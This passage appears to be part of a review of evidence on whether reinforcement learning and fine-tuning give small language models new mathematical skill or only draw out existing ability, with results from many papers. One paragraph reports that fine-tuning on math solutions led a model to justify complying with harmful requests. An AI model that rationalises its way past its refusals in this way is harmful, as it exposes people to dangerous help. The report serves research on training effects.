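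Other experiments found limits to this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part algebra problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if the model had seen some two-part examples during supervised fine-tuning. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that training on two math skills separately improved each one but rarely helped on problems that required both.

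A large gain on combined problems can come from greater reliability on each part. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins math problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. On chains of three, a 4B model scored 40.3% after reinforcement learning on single problems and 69.4% after training that included chains of two. If the model must get all three parts right and the parts are independent, its success rate on each part would only have to rise from 74% to 89%, since 0.74³ is about 0.40 and 0.89³ is about 0.70. The model may have become better at combining steps, or only less likely to fail at each one.

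### Training Qwen3-4B-Base for AIME

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the differences that produce the gain in a single small model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning, on DAPO-Math-17k, a public set of about 17,000 problems. Before training, they removed every problem that duplicated one from AIME 2022 or 2023. They chose the final version of the model using held-out problems from the same set, to avoid fitting that choice to a test.

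They tested the model on the 120 problems of AIME 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per answer. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The gain was 11.9 points on the two newer exams and 6.8 on the two older ones. If duplicates of the older problems had remained in the training set, one would expect the larger gain on the older exams. But the cleaning did not cover similar problems or Qwen3's pretraining data.

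Missing answers explain little of the gain. The base model gave no final answer in about 12% of its attempts. If it had finished these and got them right as often as the others, its score would have risen from 10.0% to 11.4% (10.0/0.88).

The trained model's answers were twice as long, with an average of 6,504 tokens. They consistently opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and contained the word "Wait" 5.7 times on average, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. To find out which differences mattered, the researchers changed the base model's output while it was writing and calculated a recovery rate:

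recovery = (score with the change − base score)/(RL score − base score)

A change that raises the score to 13.23% recovers 3.23/9.32, or 35%, of the gain. The effects of different changes can overlap, so their recovery rates need not add up to 100%.

### Sharpening the base model's own distribution

If training only makes a model favor its own most likely solutions, changing how we sample from the untrained model should have the same effect. Power sampling, a method by Karan and Du, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

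Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but only one token at a time. Suppose a model starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. A is followed by one of ten equally likely answers, and B is always followed by the same answer. A low temperature favors A. Power sampling picks B more than 99% of the time, because the single answer after B has a probability of 40%, while each answer after A has a probability of only 6%.

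No program can list every possible answer, so the method approximates this distribution. The model writes in 16 blocks and repeatedly rewrites parts of the text, favoring likelier versions. The table compares the results with those of ordinary sampling, greedy decoding and the trained model. Scores are pass@1 in percent.

| Test and base model | Sampled | Greedy | Power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
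| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 76.0 | 74.6 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.2 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.0 | 16.7 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.6 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 23.3 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of training's gain over ordinary sampling. On AIME, it recovered essentially nothing beyond what greedy decoding did. The greedy scores come from a single run of 30 questions, so small differences between these methods mean little. But training raised all seven scores well above ordinary sampling.

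This is evidence against the simplest form of elicitation, in which training only concentrates probability on answers the base model already favored. A better sampler might still work. On AIME, power sampling increased the share of answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1% and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text can have a high probability, so the method may favor it. The 8,192-token limit then leaves little room to recover.

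### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues next combined the two models to generate each answer. At every step, a program compared the models' most likely next tokens given the text so far. If the tokens differed, the program used the trained model's token; otherwise, it sampled from the base model. This sparse token replacement took about 4% of tokens from the trained model and recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%.

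| Change to Qwen3-4B-Base | Pass@1 on 120 AIME problems | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35% |
| Start with "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 17% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's likeliest token where the models disagree | 14.7 | 51% |
| Use the trained model's token where the models disagree | 18.4 | 90.5% |
| Force "Wait" at fixed kinds of places | 4.5 | Below zero |

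A word like "Alright" contains no mathematics, so it can only elicit ability the model already has. It may steer the model toward a careful style of solution from its training data. The exact share due to elicitation is uncertain because adding "I" halved the effect and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

The trained model's later choices matter more, adding another 5.2 points (interval 3.1 to 7.6) after the same opening. Using the base model's most likely tokens at the points of disagreement added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit comes from the trained model's choices rather than from reduced randomness.

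The choice of one token can matter, as in an AIME 2025 problem that asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives families of 67 and 51 pairs. In one combined answer, the base model would have started a new section after adding these to get 118, but the trained model supplied the token "Wait" instead. The text that followed, mostly the base model's own, showed that (0, 0) belongs to both families, so the correct answer is 117. The base model failed this problem in all 16 attempts, while the combination solved it in 10.

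Writing "Wait" more often is not enough to improve the model's answers. In an answer to another problem, the word led the model to recheck a false assumption about a rhombus, but the model kept the assumption and got the answer wrong. Forcing the word at fixed kinds of places cut the overall score by more than half. Nearly three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording, and it is unclear which of them affected the result.

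The "few decisions" in the paper's subtitle amount to about 250 tokens per answer taken from the trained model. Each token becomes part of the text the base model continues from, and the combined answers grew almost as long as the trained model's. The small percentage therefore understates how much the trained model affects the solution.

On MATH-500, the same sparse replacement method recovered 107% of the gain for Qwen3-4B, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B, so it also works on a model outside the Qwen family. The researchers tested the effect of the opening word only on Qwen3-4B.

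### The same models with 256 attempts

The trained model's lead disappeared with enough attempts, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. These are pass@k scores on the 120 AIME problems, in percent:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| After RL | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Sparse replacement | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
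| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| After RL | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |
| Sparse replacement | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 64.2 | 72.5 |

For Qwen3-4B, sparse replacement beat the trained model by 6.1 points at 256 attempts, with an interval of 0.8 to 11.0. It also led the base model by 5.9 points, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Using the trained model for a random 92% of the attempts and the base model for the rest reached only 61.5%, so the advantage depends on combining the two models within an answer. Zhang and colleagues infer that the trained model's useful choices don't require losing as much variety as it did.

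Lucky guesses also make the large-k scores harder to interpret, because any attempt with the right final number counts as correct. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers, compared with 8.8 for sparse replacement and 8.0 for the trained model. More varied answers raise the chance of finding a valid solution, but also of hitting the right number by accident. The comparison also holds the number of attempts equal but not the computation, and sparse replacement runs both models at every token.

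### Elicitation or new skill

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues for elicitation from similar evidence. It reports that reinforcement learning changes the preferred token at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model is uncertain, and that the new token is on average the base model's second-ranked one. On this view, training selects among steps the base model already ranked highly.

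But a model may almost never produce a solution even if every step in it is likely. Suppose ten choices decide whether an answer is right, and the base model makes each correctly half the time. It gets all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. With twenty such choices, it succeeds about once in a million. A model trained to make each choice correctly 95% of the time would succeed in 60% of attempts with ten choices and 36% with twenty. Judged by pass@1,024, the improvement would probably look like elicitation with ten choices and new skill with twenty, although the training changed the same kind of choice by the same amount.

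Finding the uncertain positions is also easier than choosing a good option at them. Zhang and colleagues could predict from the base model's confidence where the trained model would differ most. But power sampling restricted to those positions left the AIME score at 9.8%, no better than ordinary sampling. Training taught the model which option to take, even if the option was not new.

Whether greater reliability counts as greater ability depends on how people use the model. Pass@k is useful only when someone can recognize the correct answer among k attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that pass@k gives most weight to problems a model rarely solves, and proposes counting the problems the model solves in at least a chosen share of attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses a stricter measure, the probability that all of several attempts are correct. A model that solves a problem 90% of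 the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of solving it four times in a row, compared with 6% for a model that solves it half the time.

For someone who needs an AIME answer and has no key, a fairer test is to take each model's most common answer from 16 attempts. Qwen3-4B-Base then solves 20 of the 120 problems (16.7%). This closes most of the gap between its single-attempt score and the trained model's 19.3%, so much of the ability was already present before reinforcement learning. But the trained model also improves under this test, to 31 problems (25.8%), which leaves it about nine points ahead. That lead is imprecise with only 120 problems, but there is no sign here that extra attempts let the base model catch up without an answer key.

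The training therefore made Qwen3-4B better at solving AIME problems in a single attempt, provided that the exams had not leaked into its pretraining. This improvement is much weaker evidence that the model can now solve problems it could not solve before. If a program could check every attempt, as a proof checker does for formal proofs, 256 attempts would work about equally well with the original or the trained model, and the main benefit of training would be finding a correct answer in fewer attempts.

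## Whether training carries over to harder problems and other subjects

A gain that comes from fitting to one test should shrink or vanish on other tests. Researchers check this by training a model on easy problems and testing it on hard ones, or by training it on mathematics and testing it on code. The results are easy to misread because a general change, such as writing longer answers, can raise scores on every test, and a test that is far too hard or too easy can hide a real improvement.

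### School problems as training for competition problems

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B parameters. Only the 3B model is in the small range. They trained one version of each model on GSM8K and another on the algebra, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability problems from MATH. Both versions had a short round of SFT before GRPO. They then tested both versions on 1,892 MATH test problems with whole-number or fraction answers.

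The 1.5B and 3B models scored higher on MATH when trained on GSM8K than when trained on MATH itself. The table shows scores in percent by difficulty level, combined from the paper's results for each subject.

| MATH level | 1.5B, trained on GSM8K | 1.5B, trained on MATH | 3B, trained on GSM8K | 3B, trained on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 81.3 | 72.0 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| 2 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 70.6 | 70.9 |
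| 3 | 53.8 | 45.9 | 63.4 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 35.2 | 28.1 | 47.4 | 42.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | 16.7 | 14.9 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| All | 44.6 | 39.0 | 54.1 | 51.2 |

A third version, trained only on levels 1 to 3 of MATH, scored 39.4% at 1.5B and 50.4% at 3B. The difference between two overall scores has a standard error of at most 1.6 points, so the lead at 1.5B is probably not due to the choice of questions. The lead at 3B is less certain, and the leads on level 5 alone could be due to chance.

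For the 0.5B model, the paper reports the opposite, with scores of 16.3% after training on GSM8K and 20.2% after training on MATH. Yadav and colleagues suggest that very small models need training on the target dataset. But their results by subject and level imply that the GSM8K version solved 465 of the 1,892 problems, or 24.6%, which would put it ahead of the MATH version here too. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for all eight other versions, so the 16.3% may be an error.

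The advantage of GSM8K training comes almost entirely from algebra. At 1.5B, the GSM8K version solved 59.5% of the algebra problems and the MATH version solved 48.2%. On the other three subjects combined, they scored 31.4% and 30.8%. At 3B, the GSM8K version led by 6.7 points in algebra and was slightly behind on the other three subjects. Practice with school word problems may help a model set up and solve equations, but these results show no sign that it helps with geometry or counting.

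Yadav and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the training signal. A small model rarely solves a hard problem, so many groups of attempts contain no success to reinforce, and updates from these groups act as noise. Their reward for MATH could make this worse. A wrong answer to a level 5 problem earned −2.3, while an answer the program could not read earned −6. So even when all four attempts at a problem are wrong, GRPO favors the readable ones, which can change how the model writes without teaching it to solve hard problems.

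To test this account, the researchers compared training on all five levels with training on levels 1 to 3 only. On a larger set of 2,680 MATH problems, the 1.5B model scored 36.6% after training on all levels and 38.4% after training on levels 1 to 3, which took about 45% as many steps. Training on a random sample of all levels, cut to the same size, led to a lower score than either, so shorter training did not cause the improvement. However, the 1.8-point gap could come from a difference in seeds between training runs, and the 3B model showed no difference.

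The comparison between GSM8K and MATH is harder to interpret because the training problems were not the only difference. The GSM8K version had a learning rate about three times as high during GRPO, two passes through the data instead of one, and a different prompt and reward. The MATH version of the 1.5B model gave no readable answer to 18.1% of level 5 problems, so some of the GSM8K version's lead could come from a simpler answer format rather than better mathematics.

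Yadav and colleagues infer a "capacity boundary", a level of difficulty that models this small cannot learn to handle. The boundary seems to depend more on the training and the length limit than on the number of parameters. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which is the same size, scored 84.9% on MATH-500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests. It came from a base model specialized in mathematics, learned from a far stronger teacher and could write much more than the 768 tokens Yadav and colleagues allowed.

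### The same school problems and AIME

AIME problems are much harder than those in GSM8K. Of the three models that Ghosh and colleagues trained on GSM8K, only R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gained substantially on AIME 2026. With 16 attempts per training problem, its score rose from 1.3% to 6.2%, averaged over two training runs. Its odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.9 on AIME, compared with 1.3 on MATH-500 and 1.1 on GSM-Plus, the test closest to the training problems. Practice on school problems is unlikely to explain why its odds rose most on the hardest of the three tests.

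The starting score of 1.3% is also suspiciously low. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 22.3% for the same model on AIME 2025, and most small models score about as well on the 2026 exam as on the 2025 one. A short limit on answer length would explain both the low start and the gain. This model typically writes about 16,000 tokens per AIME problem, but Ghosh and colleagues capped its training answers at 512, so only answers that finished quickly could earn the full reward. In one of their examples, the untrained model finds the right amount of chicken feed, 20 cups, then reinterprets the question and finally answers 25. The trained model stops at 20. Learning to stop would help on any test with a tight limit, and it would help most on the problems with the longest answers.

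Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct, the only one of the three models between 2B and 5B, shows a narrower gain. It started at 9.1% on GSM-Plus and 11.6% on MATH-500 but gained far more on GSM-Plus. Because the starting scores were close, the difficulty of MATH-500 alone doesn't explain the smaller gain there. We would expect this pattern if the model had become better at the kind of problem in GSM8K rather than at mathematics in general. The size of the GSM-Plus gain is uncertain, though, because the two training runs differed considerably.

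The same team trained the models separately on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on code. Scores on other tests rose in 58 of 72 comparisons for mathematics, but in only 28 of 72 for science and reasoning and 17 of 36 for code. GRPO does not automatically raise scores on related tests, so the wider improvement in mathematics is more informative.

Supervised fine-tuning also helps more at some difficulty levels than at others. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) divides AIME 2024 problems into four tiers and fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model far above the small range. Between 500 and 1,000 solutions in the style of DeepSeek's R1 were enough for good results on the medium tier. Because so few examples were enough, the training probably changed how the model works through problems more than what it knows. On the hard tier, accuracy leveled off at about 65% even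 with much more data, and the hardest problems remained largely unsolved. The tiers may fall in different places for a 4B model, but the results show how an average AIME score can rise a lot without progress on the hardest problems.

### Qwen3-4B improves on every contest at once

In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report one of the broadest gains in a small model. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on DeepMath-103K, a public set of math problems, and tested saved versions of the model on eight contests, with 16 attempts per problem. The table shows scores for six of the contests, in percent. The last column compares the start of training with step 1,200.

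| Contest | Start | 100 steps | 1,200 steps | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 24.8 | 55.0 | 69.4 | 6.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 5.6 |
| AIME 2026 | 16.3 | 49.6 | 62.5 | 8.6 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 11.7 | 27.3 | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 8.8 | 32.9 | 44.6 | 8.4 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 13.3 | 29.4 | 37.5 | 3.9 |

Qwen3-4B and DeepMath-103K both came out in the spring of 2025, so neither could have included questions from the three newest contests. Leaked questions cannot explain the 46-point gain on AIME 2026. Fitting to a single contest is also unlikely, because different people write HMMT and it uses a different answer format.

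The starting scores affect how to interpret these gains. Qwen3-4B has an optional thinking mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before its answer. When a user turns this off, the chat template inserts an empty thinking section and the model goes straight to the answer. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with thinking on and off. With thinking off, the model scored 23.8% on AIME 2024, 20.4% on AIME 2025 and 17.9% on AIME 2026. These scores are close to the starting scores in the table. With thinking on, it scored 67.5% on AIME 2026.

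Wu and colleagues list their starting model as Qwen3-4B-Base in one table, but it was almost certainly the finished Qwen3-4B with thinking off. The base model is an unlikely match because Zhang and colleagues measured only about 10% for it on AIME 2024 and 2025. After 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning, the model still scored 5 points lower on AIME 2026 than Qwen3-4B did with thinking on and without this training. On the four contests that both teams tested, the training closed roughly 77% to 90% of the gap between the two modes, though the teams used different sampling settings, so these percentages are approximate.

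Recovering an existing ability can easily produce gains this broad. The model can already reason at length, check its work and change course, but it does so less often with thinking off. Careful attempts reach the right answer more often, so reinforcement learning makes them more common. Careful work helps on any contest, whatever its year or author. Broad gains are good evidence against fitting to a particular test, but they don't show whether the model learned a new skill or started using an old one more often.

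The model also improved quickly, which suggests recovery. Its average score across the eight contests rose 32 points, 22 of them in the first 100 steps. Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 14,700 solutions from a 7B model, which raised its average score by 18 points in 70 steps.

Pei and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they trained Qwen3-4B without any correct answers. For each problem, the model wrote an instruction describing a careless student who would make a typical mistake. Training then lowered the probability of tokens that the instruction made more likely. They trained the model with thinking off and tested it with thinking both on and off. Scores are percentages, averaged over eight attempts.

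| Contest | Thinking off, before | Thinking off, after | Thinking on, before | Thinking on, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.8 | 35.8 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.4 | 31.3 | 69.1 | 73.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 17.9 | 29.2 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

With thinking off, the model gained 5 to 12 points on each of the four contests, including one newer than the model, and used about twice as many words of reconsideration, such as "Wait". With thinking on, none of the gains was clearly larger than chance would produce. The method worked nearly as well when the researchers replaced the instruction with an unrelated Wikipedia passage. A developer who reported only the scores with thinking off would show improvement on all four contests, even though there was little sign of better mathematics with thinking on.

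Wu and colleagues also tried to pass the effect of their training on to other models. For each token, they compared its probability in Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning:

log(probability after / probability before)

A token scored +0.69 if it had become twice as likely and −0.69 if it had become half as likely. They then trained other models to favor tokens with high scores. Qwen3-8B's average across the eight contests rose from 18.4% to 45.3%, but Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 1.8% to almost zero.

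This fits the recovery explanation, since Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode and Qwen2.5-7B does not. But the two families also write differently, so a signal from one may not suit the other. When the researchers calculated the "before" probability with a Qwen2.5 model instead, Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.7 points. The failure therefore came at least partly from a mismatch between the models, and the small gain that remained is only weak evidence that Qwen2.5-7B lacked the ability.

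The results would show a new skill in Qwen3-4B only if the trained version outscored the untrained model with thinking on, under the same length limit. Even if it didn't, the training could still be useful, for example if the trained model reached similar scores with shorter answers.

### From mathematics to code, science and instructions

Other subjects test transfer more strictly, since a model cannot improve at programming by memorizing contest answers. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned base models, including IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base, on 20,480 math problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions with correct answers and went through the data eight times, for 640 steps in total. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions with four options, and IFEval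 tests whether a model follows instructions, which a program can check. Scores are in percent.

| Steps | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.5 | 36.3 | 7.8 | 31.6 | 55.2 |
| 20 | 20.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 26.5 |
| 80 | 74.7 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 35.0 |
| 160 | 87.9 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 43.4 | 36.0 |
| 640 | 92.9 | 54.7 | 43.8 | 50.2 | 42.3 |

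Every score fell sharply at first, including those in mathematics. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, because its 9.6% on GPQA-Diamond is far below the 25% that guessing would give, and it cannot have forgotten most of its science in 20 steps. Ren and colleagues measured answer lengths in Qwen3-14B-Base, which had a similar dip. Its MATH-500 answers grew from about 1,100 tokens to 22,700 after 20 steps, then shrank to 5,300 by the end. The model first copied the length of the training solutions and only later learned to finish its own.

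Granite trained only on mathematics, but its scores in code and science also rose substantially. Part of this gain may come from learning the answer format. Granite's starting score of 7.8% on LiveCodeBench is low for a modern 8B model, and the researchers tested it without solved examples, so it may have presented its code in the wrong format. Qwen3-8B-Base started at 29.1% and gained only 1.9 points from the same training.

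The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on other versions of the data, which helps to show what carried over:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 76.8 | 29.1 | 39.7 | 54.8 |
| Math problems, long solutions | 47.7 | 90.1 | 31.0 | 48.5 | 56.6 |
| Same problems, only the final summary of each solution | 13.3 | 77.4 | 31.8 | 45.1 | 63.7 |
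| Same problems, short human solutions of mixed quality | 7.0 | 72.5 | 7.9 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| Countdown games, long solutions | 26.0 | 87.6 | 32.8 | 41.6 | 52.3 |

Training on the summaries hardly changed the math scores, but it raised GPQA-Diamond by 5.4 points and MMLU-Pro, a larger test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, by 5.7. A gain in science after training on mathematics therefore doesn't prove that the model learned to reason better in mathematics. It may have learned to follow the question and give an answer in the right form. Training on the human solutions to the same problems had the opposite effect and cut the code score by almost three-quarters, so the style and quality of the solutions mattered more for transfer than the problems did.

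The Countdown result is better evidence of a general habit. Training on this number game more than doubled the model's AIME score, and the training data had no contest-like problems that could explain the gain. The checking and backtracking in the long solutions probably helped, as they did when Gandhi and colleagues primed Llama. AIME 2024 is older than Qwen3, so the base model may have seen its questions, but the Countdown data could not have taught it the answers.

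Training on code had an even larger effect on AIME in Qwen3-14B-Base, which is above the size range for small models. About 20,000 programming problems with long solutions raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 60.3%, compared with 66.0% after training on mathematics. Code training therefore produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain from math training. The comparison is inexact because the two datasets had different teachers, but it shows that little of a large AIME gain may depend on practice with similar problems.

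The smaller Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base recovered from the early dip but improved less than the 14B model, and the 1.7B model gained little or got worse on most tests. Ren and colleagues suggest that weaker models copy the length of the solutions without learning the procedures in them. If so, a 2B model may not show the transfer seen in a 14B one.

### Does reinforcement learning transfer better?

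In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B models on mathematics alone. They found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged general abilities.

Ren and colleagues reproduced the damage by training Qwen3-14B-Base for a single pass through their data. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2% to 54.3%, and its science score rose by less than 3 points. After eight passes, it scored 68.9% on IFEval and had gained about 20 points in science, so at least some of SFT's apparent weakness came from stopping early. Early results were also misleading for Granite, which scored 16 points lower than the base model on AIME after one pass (80 steps) but 18 points higher after eight.

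Even after longer training, Granite's IFEval score was still 12.9 points below its starting value, a larger drop than chance would easily produce on 541 tasks. The score had been recovering since step 320, so further training might have closed more of the gap. Training Qwen3-14B-Base on long math solutions also weakened its refusal of harmful requests. The share of its responses to such requests in which it justified complying, for example by calling the request educational, rose from 6.3% to 67.3%. Ren and colleagues suspect that a habit of working around obstacles had carried over to the model's own refusals.

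They also compared SFT with GRPO on the same 14B base model, using the same problems and the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five tests of math, code, science and broad knowledge, but results for general abilities such as following instructions were mixed. This does not overturn Huan and colleagues' conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, because the SFT model learned from a 32B teacher while the GRPO model had only its own attempts, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. Neither experiment isolates the training method well enough to show that one method inherently transfers better than the other.

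### Patterns that count for and against fitting

A higher score on a second test is weak evidence by itself that training carries over. How much it shows depends on how that test differs from the training data and how well the model did before training.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains on contests from before and after the model's release | Leaks explain little of the gain | Similar problems, elicitation or new skill |
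| Higher contest scores after training on a game or on code | Practice on similar contest problems is unnecessary for the gain | Answer format, elicitation or methods learned from a teacher |
| A large gain on one test and a small one on another with a similar starting score | Fitting to one kind of problem | Different answer formats or length limits |
| Broad gains that vanish when the untrained model may think at length | Recovery of an existing ability | Whether the training makes answers shorter or more reliable |
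| Lower scores in another subject | Damage to other abilities | Whether the gain in mathematics is real |

Tests on which a model scores close to zero can make a broad gain look narrow. Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat scored 0% on AIME 2026 both before and after GSM8K training with 16 attempts per problem. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.2% and training triples its odds of success. The rate rises to 0.6%, and the expected number of correct answers in 300 attempts rises from 0.6 to 1.8. The trained model would still score zero about one time in six. The same tripling of the odds would raise a model's success rate from 50% to 75%. AIME was therefore too hard to measure any change in these two models, and their zeros are not evidence that GSM8K training fitted them to school problems.

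Scores near the maximum can hide improvement. Before Pei and colleagues' training, Qwen3-4B with thinking on solved 97.2% of the AMC 2023 problems, so it could gain at most 2.8 points. On AIME 2026, it could have gained 32.5 points but gained only 0.2. The maximum score cannot explain that small gain, although training with thinking on might have produced a larger one.

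## Small models trained for one benchmark at a time

A developer who wants a high score on just one test cares little whether the gain carries over to others. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied training for a single test by having AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, fine-tune small base models without human help. In each run, the agent's only goal was to raise one model's score on one test.

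The agent received a base model, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a graphics card for data centers. It had to find its own training data and write its own code. The four base models were Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, which is just below the small range. Pairing each model with each of seven tests made 28 combinations. The rules allowed agents to run the test and read its questions, but not to train on them. All agents relied mainly on SFT. Only the Claude agents also tried GRPO, always after a round of SFT.

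### The same result against two baselines

The table shows scores in percent, averaged over the four models. The best agent was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. "Official" means the instruction-tuned versions that the models' developers released.

| Test | Base, standard prompt | Base, few-shot | Best agent | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| GSM8K | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
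| GPQA (science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

The agent tripled the average score compared with the standard prompt. Few-shot prompting, which only adds solved examples to the prompt, achieved two-thirds of that gain without any training, and all of the gain on AIME 2025. The four models answered 120 AIME questions in total, so 1.7% is two correct answers, and both 5.0% and 5.1% are about six.

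The agent's remaining lead of 5.1 points comes entirely from function calling. Each test's weight in the average is proportional to

1/(official score − base score)

so closing the whole gap on any test adds the same 6.2 points. BFCL has a weight of 0.0746, and the agent's lead over few-shot prompting there contributes 0.0746 × (75.9 − 1.7) = 5.5 points. On the other six tests combined, the agent did slightly worse than few-shot prompting.

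Neither baseline is ideal. The standard evaluation puts every question into a chat template, which base models handle badly. For the few-shot baseline, Rank and colleagues removed the template and added examples. The standard GSM8K prompt already contained ten solved examples, so the rise from 20.4% to 45.0% on that test probably comes mostly from removing the template. Rank and colleagues kept the template fixed for agents so that the agents could raise scores only through training. This is fair to the agents, but it also gives them credit for teaching a model to handle the template.

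GPQA shows how large that credit can be. The base models scored 8.5%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because the scoring program could not read most of their answers. A model that learned only to write "A" in the right place would gain about 16 points, and the best agent gained 17. Tests of base models often avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of the answer options instead of scoring generated text, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* explains.

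Rank and colleagues expect that teaching base models to follow instructions and format their answers could lift the average to around 30%. The best agent's average of 23.2% is well below that, so it is not evidence of improved problem solving.

### What ten solutions can teach

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, tested how little SFT is needed for such a gain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on ten step-by-step solutions written by its official instruction-tuned version, then repeated the training with damaged copies of those solutions.

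| Ten training examples | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct solutions | 81.2 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 79.2 |
| Solutions with the steps out of order | 69.8 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 64.4 |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.4 |
| Final answers only | 16.8 |

The official version scored 83.2%, only two points more than the model trained on ten correct solutions. Five random sets of ten examples gave nearly the same result, and using up to 2,500 examples per dataset brought no further improvement on average. The reported gain of 27 points is probably too high. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the untrained model, which would make the gain about 17 points, still a lot for ten examples.

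Yang and colleagues conclude that the model imitated a format and did not learn to reason better. Ten examples are certainly too few to teach competition mathematics. But Yang and colleagues use "format" to mean the whole step-by-step procedure, not just putting the answer in a box. Training on final answers alone could also teach the model where to put its answer, yet the score collapsed after that training, so the written steps must help the model find the answer. Much of the gain is therefore better described as elicitation, meaning that the training drew out ability the model already had.

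Few-shot prompting doesn't always bring out the same ability as fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, adding two solved examples to the prompt lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score from 51.8% to 48.0%. A fine-tuned model can therefore score much higher than a few-shot baseline without having learned any new mathematics.

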